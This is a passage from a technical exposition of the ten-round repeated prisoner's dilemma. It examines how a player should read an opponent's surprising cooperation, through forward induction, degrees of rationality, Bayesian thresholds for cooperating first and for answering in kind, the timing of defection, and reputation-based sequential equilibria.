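The tit-for-tat case is the least obvious. Ann gets nothing in round two if she cooperates, because Ben is punishing her for defecting in round one. But if she cooperates from round two through round nine and defects in round ten, she gets 26 points over those nine rounds, compared with 24 if she starts cooperating in round three and 9 if she never cooperates.

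Ann can't wait a round to find out why Ben cooperated, because he would defect in round two whether he was playing tit-for-tat, had slipped, or had set a lure. If he was trying to persuade her to cooperate, defecting in round two would end the attempt and lose her 16 points. She therefore needs a rule for inferring from his first move what to expect in the other nine rounds, and game theorists have proposed several.

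### Trusting the future whatever the past

The simplest rule is for Ann to ignore Ben's past moves when predicting his future ones. Selten's perfect equilibrium justifies this by assuming that each player has a tiny chance of making the wrong move at any point, independently of every other point, so a mistake in round one has no bearing on round two. Perea's common belief in future rationality, described earlier, reaches the same conclusion without assuming that unexpected moves are mistakes. Ann may explain Ben's cooperation however she likes, as long as she still believes he will choose rationally in later rounds.

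Whether she explains Ben's move as a slip, a lure or a moment of foolishness that has passed, she defects in round two. She can't explain it as habit, generosity or persuasion, because these would lead him to cooperate again. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, describe this attitude as "relentlessly reborn optimism", since players keep believing that everyone will play rationally from now on, however badly everyone has played so far.

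### Looking for a reason

The alternative is to assume that Ben had a reason for cooperating and to use that reason to predict what he will do next. Game theorists call this *forward induction*. In a standard example, Ben can either take 2 points and end the game or enter a second stage, in which he and Ann each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 1. If both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 4. Otherwise neither gets anything. If Ben enters, Ann can reason that he turned down 2 points, so he must be planning to choose B, since A would give him at most 1. She should therefore choose B too. Ben can foresee this, so he enters.

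In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) trace this argument to Ann's strong belief in Ben's rationality, which she holds until his moves contradict it. Entering doesn't contradict it, because one rational plan includes that move. She therefore has to predict his next move from that plan.

If Ann strongly believes that Ben is rational, she will explain his cooperation as a lure rather than a slip whenever she can find a plan that would have led him to cooperate on purpose. Most models can't express this difference because they use a single object, the strategy, for both what a player plans and what he does. *Epistemic Game Theory without Types Structures* (Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna, 2019) separates the two. In its model, a player is rational if his beliefs are coherent, his plan is the best one given those beliefs, and his moves follow the plan.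 If Ben slipped, he fails the last condition and counts as irrational, even if he planned perfectly.

### Degrees of rationality

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, many rational plans begin with cooperation, and they lead to different moves in round two. Under Battigalli's *best-rationalization principle*, Ann chooses among these possible explanations of Ben's cooperation by attributing to him the most sophisticated reasoning that his moves allow.

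We can rank players by degree of sophistication. A player of degree 1 is rational. A player of degree 2 also strongly believes that the opponent is rational, a player of degree 3 also strongly believes that the opponent has degree 2, and so on. If Ann initially believes that Ben has degree 3 and he does something that no player of degree 3 would do, she falls back on the belief that he has degree 2. If his behavior rules that out too, she falls back on degree 1. She may believe anything about him only if no rational player would have acted as he did.

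*Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) proves that if both players have every degree, they defect in every round. The result for lower degrees assumes that the players could in principle hold any beliefs about each other. If Ann has degree *m* and Ben has degree *n*, the possible courses of play are exactly those in which Ann defects in the last *m* rounds and Ben defects in the last *n*. In the ten-round game, this gives the following limits.

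| Ben's degree | Rounds in which he might cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 2 |
| 9 | 1 only |
| 10 | None |

Two players of degree 1 could produce any of 262,144 courses of play, and two players of degree 9 could produce four.

Each degree removes a round for much the same reason that each layer of belief in rationality did earlier, except that a strong belief must still hold after the moves already made. If Ann has degree 2, she still believes in round nine that Ben is rational, because nothing he could have done in the first eight rounds rules it out. She therefore expects him to defect in round ten whatever she does in round nine. If she has degree 3, she still believes in round eight that he has degree 2, and so on back to round one.

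The argument requires that earlier moves never rule out a given degree, so we also need to check that a sophisticated player could make either move in the earlier rounds. Suppose there are a few rounds left in which Ann thinks Ben might cooperate. If she thinks he would answer a defection by defecting for the rest of the game, she does best to cooperate now. If she thinks he would overlook a single defection, she does best to defect now and cooperate afterward. Ben could be rational in either case, because overlooking a defection can be rational, as the three-round game will show.

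### The most rational explanation is a lure

If Ben cooperates in the first of ten rounds, he can't have degree 10, but he can have degree 9. A player of degree 9 defects from round two on, whatever the opponent does. If Ann has degree 10, she attributes to Ben the highest degree his move allows, so she expects him to defect in the remaining nine rounds and defects in round two herself.

A player of degree 9 starts out certain that his opponent has degree 8, so such a Ben expected Ann to defect from round three on. Cooperating in round one was therefore worthwhile only if he thought it would get Ann to cooperate in round two, when he planned to defect. If he also expected her to defect in round one, he was hoping for 0 and then 5 points from the first two rounds instead of 1 and 1. So strong belief singles out the lure from the five explanations we started with, and Ann has less reason to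 see Ben's move as friendly if she takes him to be more rational.

This conclusion holds only if Ann reasons almost to the top of the scale. At degree 9, she would believe that Ben has degree 8, so he might still cooperate in round two but would defect from round three on whatever she did. She would therefore defect in round two. But at degree 8, she believes only that Ben has degree 7, so he might cooperate as late as round three. She can then expect him to cooperate in round two and copy her round-two move in round three. This is the belief that earlier made cooperating once her best plan in the ten-round game. She can therefore reasonably answer cooperation with cooperation, even though she credits Ben with much more strategic reasoning than most people would manage. In a game of 100 rounds, she would need degree 99 to be sure of defecting in round two.

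### Three rounds, and why forgiveness can be rational

With three rounds, a player of degree 1 might cooperate in rounds one and two, a player of degree 2 might cooperate only in round one, and a player of degree 3 would never cooperate. In the three-round chain of beliefs described earlier, Ann stopped believing that Ben was rational once he had cooperated, so she had degree 1. But a rational player could have planned to cooperate once and then defect twice. At degree 2, Ann would have kept believing that Ben was rational, expected him to defect in round three, and defected in round two.

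The three-round game also shows why a player might overlook a defection. Suppose this time that Ann cooperates in round one and Ben defects. She may conclude that he will cooperate in round two and copy her in round three. Given this belief, as we saw, cooperating in round two earns her 2 points more than defecting, so she does better to forgive him. The gain equals R minus P, which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so forgiving him would be better in any version of the game.

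If Ben expects Ann to forgive him, he has a good reason to defect in round one. He expects 5 points then, 5 in round two when she forgives him and he defects again, and 1 in round three, for a total of 11. If he cooperated in round one, he would expect 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. So defecting in round one needn't mean that he expects her to defect, and cooperating needn't mean that he will cooperate again.

A five-round game between two players of degree 2 shows how these beliefs can affect play. Ann starts out certain that Ben will cooperate through round four if nobody defects, and that he will forgive one defection in round one. She plans to defect in round one for 5 points, cooperate in rounds two and three, defect in round four and finish with 17 points. In round one she defects and Ben cooperates, as she expected. In round two she cooperates, but he defects because he also expects to be forgiven.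 Ann forgives him, and both cooperate in round three. Both defect in rounds four and five, since each is certain that the other will defect in the last round.

Each finishes with 10 points, twice what they would have got if both had always defected. Ann was wrong about Ben in rounds two and four, but throughout the game each player was rational and believed the other was too.

### When nobody would think of a lure

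The exact result above assumes that the players could hold any belief about each other. Battigalli and Friedenberg point out that people come to a game with a history and social conventions that rule out some beliefs. Their example uses a game like the one in which Ben can take 2 points or enter. Suppose their society has a "lady's choice convention", so everybody assumes that Ann will choose A, her favorite, if Ben enters. Entering would then give Ben at most 1 point, so he takes his 2. If he entered anyway, no rational plan that the convention allows would explain it, and Ann could believe anything about his next move. Ann strongly believes in Ben's rationality with or without the convention, but he enters only without it.

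The same thing can happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Take a four-round game and suppose that Ben's possible beliefs are limited, so that he would never cooperate in round one if he strongly believed that Ann was rational. Ann has degree 3, and with no limits on beliefs she would have to defect from round two on. She defects in round one and Ben cooperates. She can no longer believe that he has degree 2, so she believes only that he is rational. She may then expect him to cooperate in round two, and again in round three only if she cooperates in round two. If so, she gets 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 points from the remaining rounds by cooperating in round two and 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 by defecting. She cooperates in round two and defects afterwards, he does what she expects, and she finishes with 14 points to his 4.

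In the extreme case, everybody is certain that everybody else always defects, and takes it for granted that others are certain of this too. A rational player with these beliefs would not cooperate in the first round, since there would be nothing to gain. If Ben does, Ann can't explain it as rational, so strong belief in his rationality doesn't limit what she thinks next. She may decide that he will reward her for cooperating. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that common strong belief in rationality leads to constant defection under any convention, but only along the path the players actually follow. In games of one or two rounds, it also makes them plan to defect after every surprise. They don't extend this second result to longer games, and Ann's case shows that they couldn't.

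So a lure is the best explanation only if it has occurred to people that someone might set one. Players who accept the standard argument most completely, and assume that everyone else does too, have the least basis for explaining an opponent's cooperation.

### Where the two rules conflict

In the ten-round game, Ann defects in round two whether she believes Ben will play rationally from now on or looks for the most rational explanation of his past play, provided that she reasons far enough and that any belief is possible. In other games the two approaches can give opposite answers, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi show with a game of Reny's in which two players take turns to stop or go on, with two turns each.

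| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at his first turn | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at her second turn | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at his second turn | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Suppose Player 1 continues at the start. If Player 2 believes she will play rationally from then on, he reasons backward from the end. He would stop at his second turn, so she would stop at her second turn, which would give him 1 point. He does better by stopping now and getting 2.

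If player 2 looks for a reason for player 1's move, he notices that she turned down 3 points. A plan to stop at her second turn would have given her 2 at most, so she must be planning to go on again in the hope of getting 4. He should therefore go on now and stop at his second turn, which gives him 3. But player 1 could get 4 only if he gave up 3 points at the end, so she must have thought him irrational. He can't believe both that she is rational and that she strongly believed he was. Under the best-rationalization principle, he keeps the first belief and drops the second.

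Player 1 should stop at once in either case, because going on gets her 1 point if Player 2 stops immediately and at most 2 if he goes on. In games where players move one at a time and nobody is ever indifferent between two endings, the two rules lead to the same outcome when everybody reasons the same way. They can differ only about what to do after a surprise, which is Ann's situation.

### Historical equilibrium

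Under the rules so far, a player repairs her beliefs after a surprise. In Seven (2026), *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, the players' plans already determine what every possible move would mean, so no repair is needed. Each player chooses a plan with two parts. The first gives a probability to each action at each of her own turns. The second is a set of weights that make particular combinations of moves, including the opponent's, more or less likely than if all the moves were independent.

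The two players' plans together produce a single probability distribution over everything they would do at every turn. After each move, the players use this distribution to work out how likely each later move has become, given the move just made. The weights are always positive, so the calculation works even after a move that had zero probability. The plans form a *historical equilibrium* if neither player could raise her expected payoff by changing her whole plan while the other's plan stayed the same.

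Seven applies this to a three-move centipede. Player 1 can stop at once and get 2 points. If she goes on, Player 2 can stop, which gives her nothing and him 3. If he goes on, she can take 4 and leave him 1, or pass and get 3 while he gets 5. Under backward induction she stops at once, as in the earlier centipedes, and one class of historical equilibria has the same outcome.

In another historical equilibrium, she always goes on, he goes on with probability 16/21, and she then passes with probability 1/2. On average she gets 8/3 points and he gets 3. The first part of her plan gives passing a probability of only 1/5. But each player can also put a weight of up to 2 on the combination in which he goes on and she passes, and both choose 2. The combination then counts four times as much as it would if the moves were independent, so once he has gone on, the probability that she passes rises from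 1/5 to 1/2. If both had chosen a weight of 1, his move would have given no information about hers, which is how Selten treats a mistake.

Cooperative outcomes don't always survive. Suppose Player 1 could get 100 by stopping at once, and passing at the end would give her 40 instead of 200. She would then stop at once in every historical equilibrium, because the strongest weights that Seven allows can make up for at most a fourfold difference, and 200 is five times 40.

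The weak point is Player 1's last turn. She gets 4 by taking and 3 by passing, and by then Player 2 has already gone on, so her choice can't influence him. Passing is part of a good plan only because planning to pass makes him more likely to go on. Seven deliberately gives up the requirement that players choose afresh at each turn and judges only whole plans. That makes sense if a player can commit to a plan, or if her opponent can see what kind of plan she has. Ann and Ben can do neither. If we dropped the requirement in their game, we would lose the reason for defecting in round ten, which is the starting point for every other argument about the game.

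### What could justify one rule over another?

The theorems establish what follows from each rule, but not which rule a player should use. Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that their theorem should not count as unqualified support for the reasoning it describes, and that people should judge in each situation whether its assumptions are plausible. They call the assumptions about how players revise their beliefs "rather strong".

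Trusting that the opponent will choose rationally from now on is reasonable when slips are common and unrelated, as when players must choose quickly from an unfamiliar screen. Looking for the most rational explanation of the opponent's move is reasonable when the opponent has obviously thought about the game and had time to choose. A player who knows neither of these things about Ben has no reason to prefer one approach to the other. She may be better off assuming only common belief in rationality at the start of the game. She can then explain a surprising move as she likes, so either move can be rational in round two.

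A rule for interpreting the first move may also have to work when opponents know it. Suppose Ben knows that Ann would take his cooperation for goodwill and cooperate in round two. As we saw, he then does better to cooperate once and defect from then on than to defect throughout. Opponents would therefore use first-round cooperation to lure players known to read it as goodwill, until that reading was usually wrong. This is a good argument for suspicion in a population where everyone knows everyone else's habits. It is weaker when two strangers meet once, and it doesn't show that Ben was luring Ann. If he knew that she would be suspicious, he wouldn't have cooperated at all.

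A serious defect of both stricter rules is that Ann never learns from her mistakes. Suppose she has degree 10, and Ben cooperates in each of the first eight rounds while she defects. After round one, the highest degree he can have is 9, so she expects him to defect from then on. Each time he cooperates again, she lowers that maximum by one and again expects him to defect from then on. By the end of round eight, her prediction has been wrong eight times in a row, and she still expects him to defect in round nine. A player who trusts in future rationality makes the same predictions. An ordinary person would have concluded long before round nine that Ben was going to cooperate again.

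The ordinary person gets this right because she never ruled anything out. Both strict rules rank explanations that Ann had considered impossible. If she had given each of them a small probability before the game, she could have compared those probabilities after Ben's move. Suppose she had thought that one opponent in a hundred would cooperate in round one by accident and then always defect, one in a thousand would cooperate to persuade her, and one in ten thousand would cooperate to set a lure. After seeing Ben cooperate, she should think there is about a 90 percent chance that he slipped, a 9 percent chance that he wants to persuade her and a 1 percent chance that he set a lure. Under strong belief she would be certain that he set a lure, the least likely of the three, because strong belief ranks any rational explanation, however far-fetched, above an irrational one.

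Which of these habits people have is a factual question, but it is hard to investigate. Dekel and Siniscalchi want theories of this kind to use only beliefs that we could, in principle, discover by offering people bets. Before round one, we could offer Ann a bet on Ben's second move that takes effect only if he cooperates in round one. But if she is certain he won't, she has no reason to care about the terms, so we would learn nothing from her answer. We would have to ask her after he had cooperated.

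If Ann holds the probabilities in the example, she does slightly better on average by cooperating in round two, even though Ben probably cooperated by mistake. If he did, cooperating loses her a point, but if he is trying to persuade her, it gains her 16. Across the three possibilities, she can expect about 9.9 points from the remaining rounds if she cooperates in round two and stops cooperating when he does, and about 9.4 if she defects.

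## When does it pay to cooperate first, or to answer in kind?

Ann came out slightly ahead by cooperating in round two, although she thought Ben had probably slipped. The probabilities in that example were invented, but she only needs to know whether the chance that Ben will reward her is above a threshold, which we can calculate from the payoffs and the number of rounds. Ben can make the same comparison before he cooperates in round one.

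To find these levels, we drop the requirement that the opponent's strategy be a best reply. A player lists the strategies the opponent might be using, gives each a probability, and chooses the plan with the highest expected total payoff. Wilson (1986) recommended this approach in *Subjective Probability and the Prisoner's Dilemma* because he thought that game theorists rarely use "optimal" in its natural sense. He argued that players who bring their own beliefs and experience into the analysis can often justify cooperating. A follow-up paper, *Deriving and Analysing Optimal Strategies in Bayesian Models of Games*, describes Wilson's method for finding the best next move as a form of backward induction. The method needn't lead to constant defection, because the player predicts the opponent's later moves from her own probabilities instead of assuming that he reasons as she does.

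### Ben's opening move

Suppose Ben thinks Ann either always defects or is a Follower, who defects in round one but would return his cooperation through round nine.

Ben has to cooperate twice in a row to get Ann to cooperate. She can't respond to his first move until round two, and if he defects in that round, she will stop cooperating. Lindgren and Verendel call a strategy that does this a *Convincer*. It cooperates in the first two rounds whatever the opponent does, then keeps cooperating up to a chosen round as long as the opponent does too. Ben does best to choose round eight, so that he defects in round nine while Ann is still cooperating.

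| Ben's plan | His total if Ann is a Follower | His total if Ann always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperate once, then always defect | 13 | 9 |
| Convincer, cooperating through round eight | 27 | 8 |

The 27 points are 0 from round one, 21 from the next seven rounds, 5 from round nine and 1 from round ten. Compared with always defecting, Ben gains 17 points if Ann is a Follower and loses 2 if she isn't. Trying therefore raises his expected score if he thinks the chance that Ann is a Follower is more than 2/19, or about 10.5 percent.

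The lure discussed earlier, cooperating once and then defecting, beats constant defection only if the chance of a Follower is above 1/4. But being a Convincer beats both whenever that chance is above 1/15, so a lure is never Ben's best plan under these beliefs. It could be his best plan only if he expected Ann's cooperation to be brief, as the highly sophisticated players in the previous section did.

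Ben risks 2 points to find out which kind of player Ann is and to get her to cooperate if she is a Follower, since a Follower cooperates only in response to his cooperation. Both kinds defect in round one, so his second cooperative move is as much of a gamble as his first. He learns which kind she is from her move in round two.

Cooperating first becomes less attractive the longer Ben waits. Suppose Ann would respond to an invitation at any point in the game. If Ben waited until round six, he would still risk 2 points, but with only five rounds left he would need a 2/9 chance that Ann is a Follower, about twice the chance he would need in round one.

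### Ann's reply

If Ann defected in round one and Ben cooperated, he can't be a constant defector. He may be a Convincer who will cooperate through round eight, or a conditional cooperator who will defect from now on because she defected.

If Ann cooperates in round two, she learns whether he is a Convincer or a conditional cooperator. Against a Convincer she can continue through round seven and defect from round eight, which gives her 18 + 5 + 2 = 25 points from the nine remaining rounds. Against the conditional cooperator she gets nothing in round two and then 1 point a round, for a total of 8. If she defects throughout, she gets 5 + 8 = 13 from the Convincer and 9 from the conditional cooperator. Answering in kind therefore gains her 12 points against a Convincer and loses her 1 against the conditional cooperator, so it raises her expected score if the chance of a Convincer is above 1/13,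 or about 7.7 percent.

This is the chance after she has seen Ben cooperate, and it can be much higher than the share of Convincers among all the players she might have met. Suppose 3 percent of players are Convincers, 27 percent are conditional cooperators and 70 percent always defect. Ben's cooperation rules out the constant defectors, so the chance that he is a Convincer is 3 in 30, and Ann should cooperate. The number of constant defectors doesn't affect her decision. Opponents who cooperated by mistake or as a lure do affect it, because they will also defect from now on, and she should count them with the conditional cooperators.

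The calculation leaves out opponents who cooperate in every round whatever Ann does. As we saw, she should exploit such an opponent throughout. Cooperating with him through round seven would lose her 12 points, the same amount she gains by cooperating with a Convincer. She therefore has to believe that Convincers are more common than unconditional cooperators. Believing that Ben is friendly is not enough.

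### When Ann might open by cooperating too

Ben may also meet a conditional cooperator, who would have cooperated in round one without persuasion. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) calculate how likely such an opponent must be for cooperating first to be worthwhile. They compare constant defection with "grim trigger", which cooperates until either player defects and then always defects, and assume that the opponent uses one of the two.

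With our payoffs, two grim-trigger players get 30 points each over ten rounds. A constant defector gets 14 against grim trigger and 10 against another constant defector, while grim trigger gets 9 against a constant defector. By playing grim trigger instead of always defecting, Ben gains 16 points if his opponent plays grim trigger and loses 1 if his opponent always defects. He scores higher on average if the chance of facing grim trigger is above 1/17, or about 5.9 percent. Embrey and colleagues note that grim trigger isn't his best reply to grim trigger, because he could defect in round ten. That would add 2 points to his gain and lower the threshold to 1/19.

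The threshold is lower than for a Follower mainly because Ben risks only one point. If Ann defects in round one, he can stop at once. But if she might be either a Follower or a conditional cooperator, he has to decide whether to try again. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Ann is a Follower, a 5 percent chance that she is a conditional cooperator, and a 90 percent chance that she always defects. Suppose also that both cooperative types are willing to cooperate through round nine.

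| Ben's plan | His expected total |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 10.20 |
| Cooperate through round eight, but stop if Ann defects | 10.25 |
| Convincer, cooperating through round eight | 10.05 |

He should cooperate in round one and stop cooperating if she defects. Her defection would rule out the conditional cooperator and leave a 1 in 19 chance that she is a Follower, below the 1 in 15 he would need to cooperate again. So cooperating first can be reasonable even when continuing after she defects isn't.

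Ben has a reason to wait if Ann might be a Convincer. If she is a Convincer who will cooperate through round eight, he gets 30 points by defecting in round one and then cooperating through round seven, but 28 by cooperating from the start. But if she is a conditional cooperator, he gets at least 16 fewer points by waiting. If both are Followers, they wait for each other and get 10 points each.

### Longer games and other payoffs

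Both thresholds have simple general formulas. Ben should try to persuade Ann if the chance of a Follower is above

2(P − S) / [(P − S) + (N − 3)(R − P) + (T − P)],

and Ann should answer in kind if the chance of a Convincer is above

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (N − 4)(R − P)].

These assume that, as in the ten-round game, the Follower would cooperate until one round before the end and the Convincer until two rounds before it. The table compares them with the grim-trigger threshold.

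| T, R, P, S | Rounds | Chance of a Follower needed to cooperate first | Chance of a grim-trigger player needed to cooperate first | Chance of a Convincer needed to answer in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 22% | 14% | 33% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 20 | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5, 3, 1, −1 | 10 | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 10 | 33% | 22% | 25% |
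| 1.1, 1, 0.8, 0 | 10 | 64% | 32% | 40% |

Each extra round raises the potential gain from cooperation by R − P, here 2 points, but doesn't increase the loss from a failed attempt. Raising the payoff for mutual defection, P, increases that loss and reduces the gain from each round of cooperation. The temptation payoff T doesn't affect Ann's reply, since she exploits a Convincer once whether she defects in round two or round eight.

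The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even a slight chance that the opponent doesn't always defect could make frequent cooperation rational. In a game of 100 rounds, a 1% chance is enough. In the last game in the table, Ben would need to think his opponent is more likely than not to be a Follower.

Seven finds a similar condition with a solution concept that lets both players cooperate in every round. Each player must follow grim trigger with the same probability at every history, and both can follow it with certainty if and only if (N − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). Our payoffs satisfy this in any game of at least three rounds. Longer games and a larger difference between R and P again make the condition easier to meet, but S doesn't matter, because neither player doubts that the other will cooperate. The result depends on players not being able to cooperate until round ten and defect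 only then.

### When to stop

Once cooperation has started, each player has to decide when to end it. In the calculations so far, Ann and Ben each knew when a cooperative opponent would stop cooperating, and each defected one round earlier.

This is why no fixed rule for when to stop cooperating can work for both players. Picking a round at random doesn't help, because stopping in the latest round they might pick is always worse than stopping one round earlier.

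But Ann doesn't know Ben's plan. The table shows her ten-round total for several plans, first if she knows that Ben will defect from round eight, and then if she thinks he is equally likely to start defecting in any of the ten rounds. Each player defects for good once the other has defected.

| Ann plans to defect from | Ben will start in round eight | Ben is equally likely to start in any round |
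|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 | 13.6 |
| Round 5 | 22 | 17.6 |
| Round 6 | 24 | 18.1 |
| Round 7 | 26 | 18.4 |
| Round 8 | 24 | 18.5 |
| Round 9 | 23 | 18.4 |
| Round 10 | 23 | 18.1 |

If Ann knows when Ben will stop cooperating, she should stop one round before him. If she doesn't know, her best plan is to cooperate through round seven, but cooperating through any round from six to ten does almost as well.

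Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, use an insight from the economist Roy Radner to explain why it is safe to stop cooperating late. If Ann stops too late, she loses (T − R) + (P − S), or 3 points, however late she is, because she misses one chance to exploit Ben and is then exploited for one round. If she stops too early, she loses R − P, or 2 points, for each round of cooperation she gives up. A plan to defect only in round ten never leaves her more than 3 points behind her best possible reply, whereas always defecting could leave her 18 points behind.

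She also keeps the points she has already earned. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, a paper on an alternative to Nash equilibrium, emphasizes that the amount cooperation guarantees grows with the length of the game but shrinks as the end approaches. In our game, one round of mutual cooperation is enough for Ann to beat the 10 points she would get from mutual defection, since even if Ben defects in round two while she is still cooperating, she finishes with 3 + 0 + 8 = 11.

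In any round, Ann can compare defecting now with waiting one more round. Let *a* be the chance that Ben defects now, *b* the chance that he cooperates now but defects in the next round, and *c* the chance that he cooperates in both. Waiting loses her P − S in the first case and T − R in the second, and gains her R − P in the third. She should wait if

*c*(R − P) > *a*(P − S) + *b*(T − R).

With our payoffs, this means 2*c* must be greater than *a* + 2*b*. If Ben is equally likely to start defecting in any round and has not done so before round seven, *a* and *b* are each 1/4 and *c* is 1/2, so she should wait. In round eight, all three are 1/3, so she should defect.

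Friedman and Oprea make a similar comparison for a game in continuous time, where a player can respond to a defection almost immediately. As the reaction time shrinks towards zero, never defecting first does at least as well as planning to defect at any time before the end, whatever the player believes about when the opponent will defect. With slower reactions, a player who thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect early does better by defecting before the time the opponent is most likely to do so.

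### If both players work it out

If Ben is equally likely to stop cooperating in any round, Ann's best plan is to start defecting in round eight. Suppose she realizes that Ben can do the same calculation, so he won't cooperate beyond round seven. If she then thinks he is equally likely to start defecting in any of rounds one to eight, her best plan is to start in round six. If he would work that out too, she should start in round four, then in round two, and at the fifth step in round one, which brings her back to constant defection.

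This is a quicker version of backward induction, which removes one round at a time. Ann is still unsure of Ben's exact plan at every step, but that doesn't matter because her uncertainty covers fewer and fewer rounds.

The reasoning stops early if Ann thinks that some opponents don't follow it. Suppose half of them start defecting in round four and half in round nine. If Ann starts defecting in round three, she gets 18 points. If she cooperates through round seven, she gets 3 points fewer against an early defector but 10 more against a late one, for an average of 21.5. So a player who had been stopping in round five would do better to stop later. Embrey and colleagues make this point about groups in which people stop cooperating at different times. Some players will discover that enough of their partners cooperate for longer than they do, and will have reason to cooperate for longer themselves.

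But these differences can't last if everyone knows the distribution of stopping times and always chooses a best reply. Those who stop cooperating last would do better to stop a little earlier, and the argument would then repeat, as in the proof that players always defect in equilibrium. Ann will keep cooperating only if she believes that Ben might cooperate for longer than a player who had worked everything out. He may be stubborn, generous or bad at induction, or he may think that she is. The economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson included a small chance of such an opponent in their model of the game.

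How likely future cooperation must be to justify cooperating now depends on the round. Suppose Ann is sure that Ben will cooperate in this round. After that, he will either defect in every round or cooperate to the end as long as she does. Ann can defect now, or plan to cooperate until round ten and defect then.

| Round | Ann's gain from continuing if Ben goes on to the end | Her loss if he defects in the next round | Chance that he goes on to the end needed to continue |
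|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

If Ann thinks throughout that there is a 30 percent chance Ben will go on to the end, she will cooperate in round five but not in round eight.

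## Can cooperation become an equilibrium if the assumptions are slightly relaxed?

So far we have asked what Ann or Ben should do given whatever beliefs they hold. In an equilibrium, the players must also have correct beliefs about each other, and in the ten-round game that leaves only constant defection. Economists have therefore looked for small changes to the assumptions that would allow cooperation in equilibrium. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, list the main ones: doubt about the opponent, doubt about the length of the game, limits on the players' reasoning or on the complexity of their strategies, and weaker definitions of equilibrium.

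These changes put cooperation on the equilibrium path, where Ann expects it. Our puzzle began when Ben made a move that Ann had thought impossible, so for each change we also need to ask whether his cooperation would still surprise her.

### A small chance of facing tit-for-tat

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that Ann is not quite certain what kind of player Ben is. With a small probability *q*, he can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise he is rational and wants points, as before. They look for a *sequential equilibrium*, in which every move is the best one from that point on, given the player's beliefs. Those beliefs must follow from the equilibrium strategies by the rules of probability wherever those rules apply.

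They prove that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. The argument is easier to follow if we subtract 1, the payoff from mutual defection, from each of our payoffs, so that T, R, P and S become 4, 2, 0 and −1.

1. If Ben ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both players know that he is self-interested, and this is common knowledge. Backward induction applies to the remaining rounds, so both defect to the end.
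2. If Ann defected in the previous round, a self-interested Ben defects now. Tit-for-tat would do the same, and by cooperating he would give himself away and gain nothing.
3. Suppose *n* rounds remain and Ann cooperated in the previous one. She can cooperate until Ben defects on her and then defect for good, which gives her 2*n* points against tit-for-tat and loses her at most 1 otherwise. She therefore expects at least 2*qn* − 1. If she defected in the previous round, she first has to give up a point to win back tit-for-tat's cooperation, so she expects at least 2*q*(*n* − 1) − 2.
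4. A self-interested Ben can secure nearly as much by playing tit-for-tat himself. Ann does no worse if he imitates tit-for-tat throughout than if he follows his equilibrium plan, and a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind his opponent. So Ben expects at least 2*q*(*n* − 1) − 7.
5. Suppose Ann cooperated in the previous round and Ben is tempted to defect. He would get at most 4 points now and nothing later. If he cooperates, he loses at most 1 point now and can expect at least 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 7 from the other rounds. Cooperating is better whenever *n* is greater than 2 + 6/*q*.
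6. Until that point, Ann meets tit-for-tat behaviour whichever Ben she is facing. If she defects, she gains 2 points at once, but then she loses 3 in the round when she restores cooperation and 2 in every round that she puts this off. Each defection costs her at least 1 point overall, so she can't afford many of them.

If Ann gives a 1 percent chance that Ben is a tit-for-tat player, a self-interested Ben always imitates one while more than 602 rounds remain. Both types of Ben behave identically until then, so Ann's estimate stays at 1 percent. By Kreps and colleagues' formula, at most 3,210 rounds include a defection, so in a game of 100,000 rounds both players cooperate in at least 96 percent of them. Some equilibria include pointless early defections, but if we exclude every equilibrium in which both players do worse than in another, neither player defects while more than 603 rounds remain.

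For a ten-round game, step 5 guarantees nothing unless *q* is above 3/4. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. In one of their examples, Ann is certain that Ben plays tit-for-tat, so she should defect only in the last round, but the limit allows defection in the last ten.

We can work out a three-round game exactly. If the chance of tit-for-tat is between 1/4 and 2/3, there is a sequential equilibrium with these moves:

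| Round | Ann | Self-interested Ben | Tit-for-tat Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

With our original points, Ann gets 6 against a self-interested Ben and 10 against tit-for-tat, so she expects 6 + 4*q*. She would get 7 by always defecting, which is worse if *q* is above 1/4. If she cooperated in the first two rounds and defected in the third, she would expect 4 + 7*q*, which is worse if *q* is below 2/3. The self-interested Ben gets 6. If he defected in round one, Ann would know he was self-interested, and he would get 3.

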